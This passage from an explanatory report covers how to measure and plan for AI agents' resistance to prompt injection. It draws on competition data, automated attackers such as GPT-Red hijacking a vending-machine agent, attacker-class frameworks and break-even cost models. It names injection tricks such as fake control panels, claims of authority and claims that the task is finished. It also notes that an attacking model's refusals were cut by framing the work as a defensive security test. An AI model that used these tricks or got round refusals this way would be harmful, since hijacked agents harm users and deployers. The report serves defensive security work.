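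The organisers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. How well an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had originally succeeded against.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not a transfer | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
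| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% against Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% against more vulnerable models |

An attack that beats a strong model is therefore much better evidence of skill than one that beats a weak model. The replayed set included only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, and participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model to another, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they were. Even so, a thousand successful attacks on Qwen3 VL might not have included one that would work on Opus 4.5.

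A few people also strongly influenced the results. One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which used a fake control panel and a claim that the agent was inside a simulation. Between them, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Without this participant, the competition would have had almost as many attempts but might not have produced its most widely effective attack.

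### Hours of expert work

An expert-hour is an hour of work by someone with a stated level of skill. It covers studying the agent, writing attacks and reading the results. Time when a program runs unattended counts as compute instead.

"Expert" can mean very different things in two test reports, so testers should first show their skill on a common target. A developer could give each team the same older model and record how long each takes to break it. If one team takes two hours and another takes eight, an hour of the first team's time is worth about four of the second's, at least on similar agents. The model should be fairly hard to break, because the competition showed that success against an easy one is little evidence of skill.

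The UK AI Security Institute has timed experts on a related problem, finding a universal jailbreak, which is a general method of getting a model to answer harmful requests that it should refuse. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the time its testers needed rose about fortyfold, from minutes to several hours, between two models released six months apart. If the models were equally hard to break, and each time came from a single search with a constant chance of success per unit of time, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first in only one of 41 cases, so the increase is probably real.

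Those times are for misuse by users, who type directly to the model, read its answer and try again. An attacker who injects text through a web page, by contrast, has to make an agent act while it works on another person's request, and often can't see what it did. An injection could take many more or many fewer hours, so a developer can use the institute's method but not its numbers.

A developer who wants an average time should include the experts who failed. Suppose four experts attack an agent. Three succeed, after 6, 15 and 40 hours, and the fourth gives up after 40. If successes come at a constant rate, the best estimate of the average time to a success is the total time divided by the number of successes:

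(6 + 15 + 40 + 40) ÷ 3 ≈ 34 hours

Leaving out the fourth expert would give an estimate of 20 hours and make the agent look weaker than it is. Even with that expert included, there are only three successes, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 163 hours. A test with four experts therefore can't reliably distinguish an agent that withstands 20 hours of work from one that withstands 100.

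The amount an expert can do in an hour also changes over time. A tester who has an AI model write and run attack variations gets more done than the same person did two years earlier, so a report should give the date of the test and the tools used as well as the hours.

### The price of a working attack

Measuring effort in money puts time, skill and equipment on one scale. In 2002, Stuart Schechter's paper *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* proposed measuring a product's security by the cost of finding a new vulnerability. The seller offers a reward and raises it until somebody delivers one. The highest reward that nobody claims suggests a minimum for that cost, and the reward that somebody finally claims gives an approximate maximum.

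In the contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second*, entrants beat all 40 challenges for $20,000, an average of $500 per challenge. The $40,000 for Dziemian and colleagues' competition comes to less than $5 per successful attack. These averages probably understate the cost of the work, because many entrants win nothing and take part for practice, reputation or fun. The second average is also lower because it counts near-copies as separate attacks.

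Permanent bounties pay more for a single attack. When Google opened a bounty for its AI products in October 2025, it offered up to $20,000 before bonuses for an attack that makes a leading product take harmful actions in a user's account.

Suppose nobody claims a reward of that size. An expert has a financial reason to try only if

q × R > w × h

where R is the reward, h is the hours of work, w is the value of an hour, and q is the chance of finding an attack, reporting it first and having the company accept it. With a reward of $20,000, a 20% chance of being paid and an hourly value of $200, the work is worthwhile up to 20 hours. If many experts know of the reward, the lack of a claim suggests that few of them expected a 20% chance of payment for 20 hours' work. It doesn't show that finding an attack costs $20,000.

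A reward may also go unclaimed because few people have heard of it, the rules exclude the easiest attacks, or finders expect to earn more elsewhere. An attack that takes $10 from each of 10,000 users is worth $100,000 to a thief, who can use it repeatedly, while a bounty normally pays once. Exclusions matter for agents because companies and researchers disagree about what counts as a vulnerability, as Anthropic and Rehberger did over Claude Code. An unclaimed reward is better evidence that an agent is hard to attack if the company has clear rules and has already paid for similar attacks, because skilled people then have a reason to look for one.

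A claimed reward shows that someone was willing to deliver an attack at that price, but the attack may have taken them only an hour. Companies could learn more by asking each successful claimant how long the work took, what tools they used and how many other ideas failed.

### An AI attacker that beat human testers

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) introduced an AI attacker and tested it against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. The attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI had trained it on different scenarios and attack goals.

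The gap probably overstates the difference in skill. The human figure may come from the original competition, where GPT-5.1 joined only in the second main round and received fewer attempts than the other models, and where participants could switch to an easier target at any time. GPT-Red had no easier targets to switch to and could refine each attack on a copy of the target. Still, the gap of 71 percentage points is far larger than the one in the 2025 comparison, where the best person and the program were about two scenarios apart.

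GPT-Red also succeeded outside the benchmark. OpenAI gave it a description of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office, and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the system, describes how the attacker acquired this skill. It earned rewards for successful attacks while a varied group of defending models learned to resist them. The training used about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this type. Once such an attacker exists, each further use requires only the compute to run it, whereas a company must pay human experts for every extra hour.

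Ordinary models are also becoming capable attackers. On the competition scenarios, GPT-5.5 without special training roughly matched human testers when it wrote a single attack, and did better when it could test its ideas on the target first. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same target and number of queries, a model succeeded more often when it could read each result before writing the next attempt than when it made every attempt independently.

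### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

Automated attackers can produce many more successful attacks than people, but many of these may be variations on the same idea. OpenAI said in 2024 that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work. Newer attackers succeed much more often but still repeat strategies.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment, published in November 2026, that shows why this matters for defence. Researchers ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same small model and 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks new to both.

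The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. Its most effective attacker hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the copy trained on the smaller collection. In a single comparison, a difference of eight tasks could be chance, and the researchers had chosen all 40 because simple attacks already worked on the original model. But they found the same pattern in three of four set-ups. They attributed it at least partly to repetition. Once an attack program found a trick that worked, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished, it kept using that trick. Both programs had checks meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

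Damianakis and Psounis measured repetition by sorting successful attacks into 34 techniques, such as claiming authority or switching language. Their strongest attacker claimed authority in over 99% of its successes. Of their two untrained attackers, the one that kept rewriting a single opening text broke far more scenarios than the one that used the catalogue, but its successes covered only 20 techniques, while the other's covered 31. All 20 had appeared by the 100th attempt, though later attempts broke more scenarios.

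A developer can summarise this kind of repetition in one number. If each successful attack in a collection uses one technique, and sᵢ is the share of attacks using technique i, the effective number of techniques is

1 ÷ Σ sᵢ²

A collection of 1,000 attacks spread evenly over ten techniques scores 10. If 900 of the attacks use one technique and the other 100 are spread evenly over ten others, the score is only about 1.2, even though the collection includes eleven techniques. Attacks that combine techniques need a more careful count, but even a rough score is more informative than reporting that an agent withstood thousands of attacks.

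An attacker can succeed by repeating a single trick, but a test that finds only one is weak because a developer may fix that trick and conclude that the agent is secure. To measure variety, a tester has to keep searching after the first success. Damianakis and Psounis stopped at the first success in each scenario to save money, so their counts may miss other techniques that would have worked.

### Whether skill still needs separate scoring

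If anyone can rent an AI model that attacks as well as an expert, a developer could reasonably stop counting the expertise an attack requires as part of an agent's protection. OpenAI says the automated attacker it built to test its Atlas browser becomes more capable as the underlying models improve. Models already seem to provide much of an ordinary competitor's skill, since GPT-5.5 matched human testers without special training.

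The choice of attacking model still makes a large difference. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares two models writing attacks against GPT-5 within the same search program. When the program looked for reusable texts that would work across many tasks, the texts succeeded 0.4% of the time with GPT-5-mini as the attacker and 4.7% of the time with GPT-5. For texts written for a single task, the stronger attacker raised the success rate only from 2.8% to 4.5%. Skill therefore mattered more for the reusable texts, which take less effort to repeat. A search for a reusable text took about 2.4 hours, so a person with little training could run one in an afternoon.

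That person would still have to get the attacking model to cooperate. In Hofer and colleagues' tests with GPT-5-mini, about 47% of outcomes were initially refusals or empty texts. Describing the work as a defensive security test and changing how the program scored refusals cut this to about 23%. Someone can avoid the problem by downloading a model without such restrictions, but that model may be a weaker attacker.

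Public attack programs also make little progress against the most resistant agents. Damianakis and Psounis ran four of them against Claude Haiku 5.5 in up to 97 scenarios. One fixed, published text broke four scenarios on its own. The best program broke six, with up to 529 attempts per scenario.

Training a better attacker is difficult for the same reason. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) explains that an attacker learns by comparing attempts that succeed with attempts that fail. Against a very resistant model, every attempt may fail, so the attacker has nothing to learn from. The paper's solution is to train the attacker against a series of increasingly resistant models, which takes knowledge and compute that a casual attacker doesn't have. OpenAI has both, but it keeps GPT-Red for internal use.

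Skill should therefore remain a separate factor, although the level of attacker skill an agent must withstand to earn credit will keep rising. A developer can describe an automated attacker's skill by naming the model, its training and tools, and its results on a common target. Those results should come from more than one run. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini in 28 runs and found up to an eightfold difference in outcomes when only the random starting point changed.

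Human experts can concentrate on the scenarios that the best available attack program failed to break. If they break one within an hour, the program was a poor substitute for a skilled attacker, and the developer shouldn't rely on its failure to break other scenarios. If they spend 50 hours on one without success, the developer can report that the agent withstood 50 expert-hours of effort in addition to the program's attacks, and rerun the program's test when a stronger attacking model comes out.

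## Which attacker to plan against

A developer who can measure attacker effort still has to decide how much to plan for. Some researchers assume the strongest possible attacker, while others plan against a particular attacker with a limited budget, because real attackers have limits.

### The argument for an attacker without limits

*The Attacker Moves Second* assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of compute. The first assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and a defence that depends on keeping its design secret can then fail everywhere it is used.

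The argument against limiting compute is that limits make weak defences look strong. If researchers stop an attack early, they can't tell whether the defence held or the search was too short. Cryptographers do exclude attacks that need more computation than any existing technology can deliver. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a billion computers each trying a billion values a second would need around five trillion years on average to find the key. The paper contrasts this with a defence that a GPU cluster can beat in 24 hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, a day on 64 GPUs costs about $4,600.

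This standard is hard to use for agents because almost everything fails it, including all twelve defences in the paper. An agent that a beginner can hijack in an afternoon and one that resists experts for three months both count as broken, although users would much prefer the second. The paper's stated aim is to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Since every test has a budget, a developer who insisted on this standard would never release an agent that reads strangers' text. That may be the right decision for some agents, but the standard doesn't help the developer choose between the others.

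### The argument for a limited attacker

Real attackers have to pay for their attempts, often know little about the target, and may get caught. Anthropic relied on the last two limits when it called its tests of Claude Opus 5 deliberately permissive. If these limits hold, an agent that fails a severe test may still be safe enough to use. Planning for an all-knowing attacker could then delay a useful product, or add so many approval requests that users stop reading them.

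Each of these limits is weaker for agents than it sounds. An attempt takes little effort, text on a public page can hijack agents the attacker knows nothing about, and attackers can practice on a private account without alerting a victim. The argument works best for an agent that has custom tools, runs inside a single company, and can be reached by outsiders only through a monitored channel.

A developer who already knows from testing roughly what the agent can withstand may also be tempted to plan for a slightly weaker attacker. Choosing the attacker before the test, and having someone outside the product team approve the choice, would make this harder.

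### Judging a defence and deciding on a release

The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate judging a defence from deciding whether to release a product. A researcher who publishes a new filter doesn't know who will rely on it, and attackers can read the paper, so it makes sense to judge the filter by the strongest attack anyone can devise. A developer deciding whether to release a particular product knows its permissions, and needs to know whether its likely attackers have the resources to succeed.

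Suppose testers who know the full design break an agent after 30 expert-days and $6,000 of compute. The defence has failed, and the result also informs the release decision by showing that a successful attack takes at most that much labour and compute. Perhaps nobody would put that much effort into attacking an agent that only summarises public news, but somebody probably would if the agent approved invoices.

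A developer can therefore test with the strongest attacker available and compare the resources each successful attack used with those available to the attacker it is planning against. Imitating that attacker by giving ordinary testers a small budget is riskier, since the testers may fail only because they didn't think of something that a real attacker will.

### Four security levels for industrial control systems

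IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of factories, power grids and other automated plants. According to the IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, its four security levels match the required protections to the strength of a potential attacker. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* summarises the attackers like this:

| Level | Attacker | Skills | Motivation | Means | Resources |
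|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Casual or accidental violator | None | Mistakes | Unintentional | One individual |
| SL2 | Cybercriminal or hacker | Generic | Low | Simple | Low: an isolated individual |
| SL3 | Hacktivist or terrorist | Specific to control systems | Moderate | Sophisticated attack | Moderate: a hacker group |
| SL4 | Nation state | Specific to control systems | High | Sophisticated campaign | Extended: teams from several disciplines |

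In the documentation for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, SL3 attackers also have moderate resources and sophisticated means, but they are experts and companies attacking for profit. Both descriptions fit SL3 because the level depends on what attackers can do. But a tester can't tell from "moderate" whether to spend $5,000 or $500,000. PLCnext's SL4 attackers are government organisations that pursue specific targets regardless of cost, which makes them close to the attacker without limits.

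The standard's division of responsibility would suit agents well. In Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security*, the plant's owner assesses the risk and sets a target level, while each component has its own capability level. IEC (2019) distinguishes both from the level a system achieves. An agent's developer could likewise state what the agent withstands with its standard safeguards, and a company deploying it could set a target for each use. Testing the installed agent would then show whether it meets the target.

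The owner divides a plant into zones and gives each zone its own seven levels, one for each basic requirement. In one of the IEC's examples, a zone needs level 3 for identifying users, controlling what they do, system integrity and availability; level 2 for restricting data flows; and level 1 for confidentiality and response to events. An email agent might instead need level 3 for confidentiality and level 1 for availability, because a day without summaries does little harm.

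If old equipment can't meet a requirement directly, the owner may use a compensating measure. A developer whose model can't resist strong injections could similarly require a person to approve every payment.

A control system is given a level if it meets that level's list of technical requirements, and this method is harder to apply to AI agents. Nobody has a list of defences that reliably stops prompt injections from a given class of attacker, so evaluators would have to determine an agent's level by attacking it.

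### The design basis threat

A design basis threat is an official description of the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to defeat. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has described these attackers in its rules since 1979 and requires sites to defend against them "with high assurance". The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, explains how governments should write a design basis threat.

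Intelligence agencies, police, the regulator and other bodies first collect information on possible attackers. The authority in charge rules out those who lack the ability or the motive to cause unacceptable harm, and groups the rest into types. It then adjusts their assumed abilities for policy reasons. It tends to raise them when the threat is uncertain, and may lower them because of the cost of protection. Finally, it adapts the description of the attackers to particular sites. Operators can comment, but the authority makes the final decision.

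Several of the IAEA's rules would help agent developers choose which attacker to plan against. The authority making that choice shouldn't leave out an attacker because existing security would stop them, since an operator might later remove that security. By the same rule, a developer couldn't ignore attackers who hide instructions in images just because the current filter catches them. Each type of attacker must also have a realistic combination of abilities, which rules out a lone hobbyist with a state's budget. The authority records its reason for excluding any attacker and reconsiders if new information undermines that reason.

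The government also sets the level of attacker ability above which the state, rather than the operator, is mainly responsible for defence, although the operator may still have to help. Under NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), companies applying for a reactor licence don't have to design specifically against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person.

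A nuclear reactor's owner can leave attacks by foreign states to its own government, which has armed forces. An AI agent's developer who doesn't plan for foreign intelligence services has no such backing unless somebody has agreed to provide it, and the police can't intervene before a hijacked agent forwards a mailbox. The developer should say who is responsible for attackers stronger than the agent is built to withstand, whether that is the deployer, an insurer, a government agency or nobody. If nobody is responsible, users should know that before they connect their accounts.

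Giving the decision to a public authority reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't end arguments about cost. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes a major revision of the US rules. The NRC says it would replace decades-old prescriptive requirements with performance-based ones that address "credible risks" and reduce unnecessary burdens. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that plant owners could dramatically weaken their protection against terrorists, and that the changes aim to save owners money.

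The public can't easily judge such disputes, because the IAEA advises governments to keep a design basis threat confidential. An AI agent's developer could publish at least the budget and working time of the attacker it planned against, because buyers need these figures to compare products.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND uses numbers to define five classes of operation for stealing a model's weights, or internal parameters. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same classes to the theft of AI developers' research ideas.

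| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| 2. Opportunistic professional | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| 3. Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
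| 4. Leading cyber institution, standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support |
| 5. Top institution, top-priority operation | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades |

Insiders and crime syndicates are both in the third class because stopping them takes a similar investment, although insiders have much less money and much more access. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. The class titles are only examples, and the definition applies where the two conflict, which avoids the uncertainty over who belongs in SL3.

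Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would take to protect an asset from each class of attacker, but leave companies to choose which class to defend against. A company might protect its weights against the fourth class and its research ideas only against the second. An agent developer could likewise choose separately for reading documents and for sending money.

RAND's estimates of what each class can do are less useful for agents. The report leaves out prompt injection unless it leads to running code, since other injections are unlikely to help steal weights. The experts RAND consulted also agreed much more about the first three classes than about the top two, so any claim that a system resists a state attacker is less certain.

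Weight theft usually targets a single company. RAND puts even experienced hackers in the lowest class when their attacks are completely untargeted. For agents, an untargeted attack may be the most harmful kind, because an expert can spend weeks on one text and then place it where thousands of agents will read it. Attacker classes for prompt injection should therefore be based on the effort spent finding the text, even if the attacker distributes it carelessly.

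RAND's scores give the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of operations. If 100 independent operations each have a 1% chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year.

### An illustrative ladder for injection

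The ladder below shows how a developer might describe the attackers an agent could face. Its figures are illustrative, not estimates of what real groups spend. The budgets cover compute, accounts and purchased information, but not wages.

| Attacker | Working time | Money | Knowledge of the agent | Typical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier of published attacks | One person, an afternoon | $50 | Public information | Pastes known texts into a page or email |
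| Lone specialist | One person, two weeks (10 person-days) | $5,000 | Tool names and typical replies, learned from a private account | Adapts a public attack program |
| Criminal group | Five people, three months (300 person-days) | $250,000 | System prompt and defences, from leaks or a contractor | Trains an attacker on a replica of the agent |
| State service | Fifty people, a year (11,000 person-days) | $20 million | Full design, possibly from an insider | Combines injection with break-ins and bribery |

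At the earlier example price of $1.80 per attempt, the copier can afford about 27 attempts, the specialist about 2,800 and the criminal group about 139,000. The specialist could also easily pay to train an attacker like the one Damianakis and Psounis tested.

Running a fixed suite of attack texts, each repeated a few dozen times, comes close to testing the agent against the copier. The specialist requires much more testing. By the constant-rate formula, limiting the specialist's chance of success to 5% takes 584 person-days of testing without a successful attack. The same limit for the criminal group takes about 17,500 person-days, or roughly 80 years of work for one person.

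Published tests often combine features of different attackers. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario, which is well within the specialist's budget. But it had also trained on the test scenarios beforehand, and an outsider would need something like the criminal group's replica to do that. A test report that lists the attacker's money, time and knowledge separately lets readers see such combinations.

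Less capable attackers can also use attacks developed by more capable ones. A criminal group that has found a working attack text can sell it, and the buyer then needs no more skill than a copier. A developer who plans only for copiers assumes that nobody more capable will publish or sell an attack on the agent.

### When skill gets cheaper

The main objection to classes of attacker is that abilities spread quickly. ISASecure notes in a guide to IEC 62443 that attackers' means, resources, skills and motivation have all increased significantly. This makes phrases such as "simple means" and "generic skills" ambiguous. The level protects against less and less of the real threat if they refer to what was simple when the standard was written, but if they refer to what is simple now, the requirement becomes stricter without anyone deciding that it should.

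Agents face this problem sooner because ordinary AI models can already do part of the specialist's work. An attacker level defined as "able to adapt a public attack program" would soon include almost anyone willing to pay for an AI subscription.

A rung defined by money stays meaningful for longer. The tester buys the best attack that $5,000 can pay for on the day of the test, so the test keeps up with attackers while the definition stays the same. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If the cost of attacks fell at the same rate, an attack that costs C today would come within a budget of B after

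t = 8 × log₂(C ÷ B) months

A $40,000 attack would thus be within the specialist's $5,000 budget after 24 months. The IAEA suggests reviewing a design basis threat every 12 to 18 months, and attack costs would fall by a factor of about three to five in that time. The rate describes progress in language models, so attack costs may fall faster or more slowly. The IAEA also calls for an early review when an event significantly changes the threat, and the release of a much better attack program would be a good reason for one.

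However, money doesn't fully determine what an attacker can use. Outsiders can't rent OpenAI's GPT-Red at any price, and a criminal with stolen accounts may get compute for free. A single leaked system prompt can also give the copier knowledge that only the criminal group had the day before.

A rung should therefore state the attacker's money and working time as numbers, and define skill as whatever the attacker could hire or rent with those resources on the date of the test. It should list the attacker's knowledge item by item, so that when something leaks, the developer can add it to every rung's list and test again.

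## Scaling the required effort with permissions and exposure

Developers should decide how strong an attacker to plan against based on the agent's permissions and exposure. Permissions are what the agent can read, change, send or spend without further approval. Exposure is how many outsiders can put content in front of the agent, how often they can do so, and how many copies of the agent they can reach. Developers can use a simple profit calculation to work out from both how much attacker effort the agent should withstand.

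### When an attack pays

Suppose the discovery cost of a working injection text, in labour and compute, is F dollars. The attacker then puts the text where n agents will read it before the developer fixes the weakness. Each exposure costs the attacker c dollars, perhaps for sending an email or buying an advertisement, and succeeds with probability q. Each success brings in v dollars. An average exposure therefore earns qv − c, and the attack pays if

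n(qv − c) > F

The required effort is the discovery cost at which the two sides are equal. If finding a working text costs more than that, an attacker motivated only by money will choose another target. More permissions raise v, and more exposure raises n. The rule separates F from c because the attacker pays F once and c at every exposure. Smartcard evaluators similarly score finding an attack separately from repeating it.

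In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith (2003) asked how much security a packaged product needs when many organisations install it and thieves can use a single flaw against many of them. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research later told a workshop that such attacks are attractive because the rewards grow in proportion to the number of targets while the costs grow more slowly, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

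Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that a mass attack must be profitable on average. Knowing a dog's name may open an occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts are worth. An injection text that works on every copy of an agent avoids the cost of researching each target, because the attacker can send the same words to everyone. If the attacker has to rewrite the text for each target, c may rise from a cent to many dollars, and the attack may become unprofitable however many targets there are.

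### Three invented agents

The figures below are illustrative. The public summariser condenses web pages and holds little of value. The shopping agent can buy what it finds. The coding agent works inside one company and can read a single valuable secret, such as the key to a customer database.

| Agent | n | q | v | c | Break-even discovery cost | Attacker-days at $1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
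| Public summariser | 10,000 | 1% | $5 | $0.01 | $400 | 0.4 |
| Shopping agent | 100,000 | 1% | $500 | $0.01 | $499,000 | 499 |
| Internal coding agent | 1 | 20% | $200,000 | $0 | $40,000 | 40 |

For the summariser, each exposure earns the attacker 1% of $5, or five cents, and costs one cent. Ten thousand exposures therefore yield a profit of $400, and the attacker loses money if finding the text takes more than about half a day. The coding agent needs a hundred times as much resistance, or 40 days, even though the attacker can reach only one copy of it. On the illustrative ladder of attackers, that is beyond the lone specialist but well within the criminal group's means. The shopping agent would have to withstand most of the criminal group's budget of 300 person-days and $250,000.

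Changing one input can move these figures a long way.

| Agent | Change | New break-even cost | Attacker-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summariser | Each exposure costs $0.05 | $0 | 0 |
| Shopping agent | The developer fixes the weakness after 10,000 exposures | $49,900 | 50 |
| Internal coding agent | The success rate is 2% | $4,000 | 4 |

An attack can't pay at any scale if q is below c ÷ v. For the summariser, that limit is 0.2%, and a developer could hope to show in a test that q is below it. For the shopping agent, the limit is 0.002%, or one success in 50,000 exposures. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 150,000 independent exposures without a success to show that the rate is that low.

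The coding agent's figure assumes that the attacker has only one try. Ten tries raise the chance of stealing the secret at least once from 20% to 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Stealing it again adds nothing, so the attack is then worth about $178,500, and the required effort rises from 40 to 179 attacker-days. The same agent therefore needs to withstand much less effort if the company blocks a sender after the first suspicious message.

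Attackers can also choose between a text that is easy to find and one that works more often. Suppose testers of the shopping agent need 600 days to find a text that succeeds 1% of the time, but only 20 days to find one that succeeds 0.1% of the time. The more reliable text would cost $600,000 to find and earn $499,000, so nobody would look for it, but the less reliable one would cost $20,000 and earn $49,000. The agent fails because of the less reliable text, so testers should record the discovery cost and success rate of every attack they find, not only the most reliable one.

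### How much testing the rule demands

An attacker doesn't know in advance how long the search will take, so they decide whether to start based on the average. That average must be at least 40 days to make attacking the coding agent unprofitable. By the earlier constant-rate formula, a developer needs 40 × ln 20, or about 120, days of testing without a successful attack to show this with 95% confidence.

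That is far less than the 2,336 clean days needed to show that a 40-day attack has at most a 5% chance of success.

| Agent | Clean days to show that the attack doesn't pay | Clean days to show a success chance of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Public summariser | 1.2 | 23 |
| Internal coding agent | 120 | 2,336 |
| Shopping agent | 1,495 | about 29,100 |

The two columns differ because they support different claims. The break-even rule relies on attackers working out that an attack would not be profitable and staying away. If the average search takes exactly 40 days, an attacker who spends 40 days on the coding agent anyway has a 63% chance of success. The rule makes testing affordable for some agents, but the developer has to be fairly sure that the likely attackers want money.

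### Attackers who don't want money, and victims who lose more than the thief gains

Schechter and Smith analyzed only thieves, who avoid attacks they expect to lose money on, and contrasted them with terrorists. For someone who hijacks agents to cause damage, v is zero in dollars, so the rule sets no required effort. A developer could assign a dollar value to what a state or a vandal wants, but that value would be a guess about the attacker's motives.

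The rule also ignores the harm to victims. A thief might sell a stolen address book for $5, while its owner spends a week warning contacts about fraudulent messages. If the developer considers only the thief's $5, the agent may get no more than the $400 worth of protection given to the summariser.

Even when the attackers are thieves, a developer rarely knows n or v before release. Suppose the shopping agent's developer thinks an attack could reach 10,000 to a million agents, and each success could bring in $50 to $5,000. With the other inputs unchanged, the break-even cost is anywhere from $4,900 to about $50 million. The rule is more dependable for comparing two designs of the same agent, because cutting what an attacker can steal to a tenth cuts the requirement to roughly a tenth, whatever n is.

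### Starting from tolerable harm

Instead of the attacker's profit, a developer can start from the harm that users and others should have to bear. Let h be the harm from each success, counting everyone affected, and T the highest average harm that is tolerable over a year. If somebody finds a working text, it causes harm of nqh on average. The chance p that anyone finds one during the year must then satisfy

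p ≤ T ÷ (nqh)

If attackers together spend A days on the agent during the year, the average effort needed to find a working text has to be at least

A ÷ ln(1 ÷ (1 − p))

Suppose hijacked summaries mislead readers about product recalls, and each success causes $300 of harm. With 10,000 exposures and a 1% success rate, one working attack text causes $30,000 of harm. If $1,500 of expected harm a year is tolerable, the chance that anyone finds such a text in a year can be at most 5%. If vandals and hobbyists spend a total of 20 days a year trying to find one, it has to take them about 390 attacker-days on average, compared with 0.4 under the break-even rule.

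The two methods differ most when victims lose far more than attackers gain, as they do here. But the harm method can also require less resistance than the break-even rule. Suppose the shopping agent's operator is willing to write off $600,000 of fraud a year. One attack that succeeds 1,000 times at $500 each costs $500,000, which is within that budget, so p can be 100% and the harm method requires no resistance. But the attack is profitable, so thieves would look for a new text after each fix, and the second one would push losses over the budget. An operator who tolerates losses therefore has to estimate how many attacks a year the agent would attract, which the break-even rule helps to predict.

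A developer can calculate both figures and require the higher one. The harm method has its own weakness because somebody has to choose T. A developer who chooses it alone may give too little weight to losses that fall on users and the people they correspond with.

### Grading agents without a price

Several published methods grade agents by what they can do, without estimating an attacker's profit. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes one called AIVSS, which rates a weakness according to the agent it appears in. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) introduced the current version in March. The assessor starts with the weakness's score on CVSS, the usual 0-to-10 severity scale for software flaws, then rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. These include its freedom to act without a person's sign-off, the power of its tools, its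 memory between sessions and its ability to take on other users' roles.

If B is the CVSS score and S is the sum of the ten ratings, the AIVSS score is

(B + (10 − B) × (S ÷ 10) × t) × m

The value of t is 1 if attackers already use the weakness, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The value of m is 1 if the agent has no effective safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that testers have validated.

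In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goals until it gives inaccurate answers. The weakness has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but the scores for the assistant's features total 6.5, which adds 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5 points. The resulting score of 7.1 moves the weakness from the Low band to High. In such cases, OWASP advises developers to restrict the agent, for instance by giving it fewer tools or more human oversight, because patching the underlying flaw would barely reduce the risk.

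That advice fits the break-even rule, but permissions affect the score much less than they affect the rule's requirement. If B is 5, reducing the agent's tools from full power to read-only lowers the score by about half a point. The CVSS score may also fall, since it reflects how much damage the flaw can do. Under the break-even rule, if a hijacker could get only $5 of data from each user once the shopping agent lost its ability to pay, removing that ability would cut the requirement from $499,000 to $4,000. None of the score's ten features measures how many copies of the agent an attacker can reach, so an agent with ten users can score the same as one with ten million.

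The scores also cluster at the top of the scale, with all ten of OWASP's worked examples rated High or Critical. OWASP warns assessors not to average the scores or treat small differences as meaningful. It suggests that a committee use the scores and its own judgement to class each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk and decide how deeply to test it. The committee still has to work out how many days or attempts each class needs.

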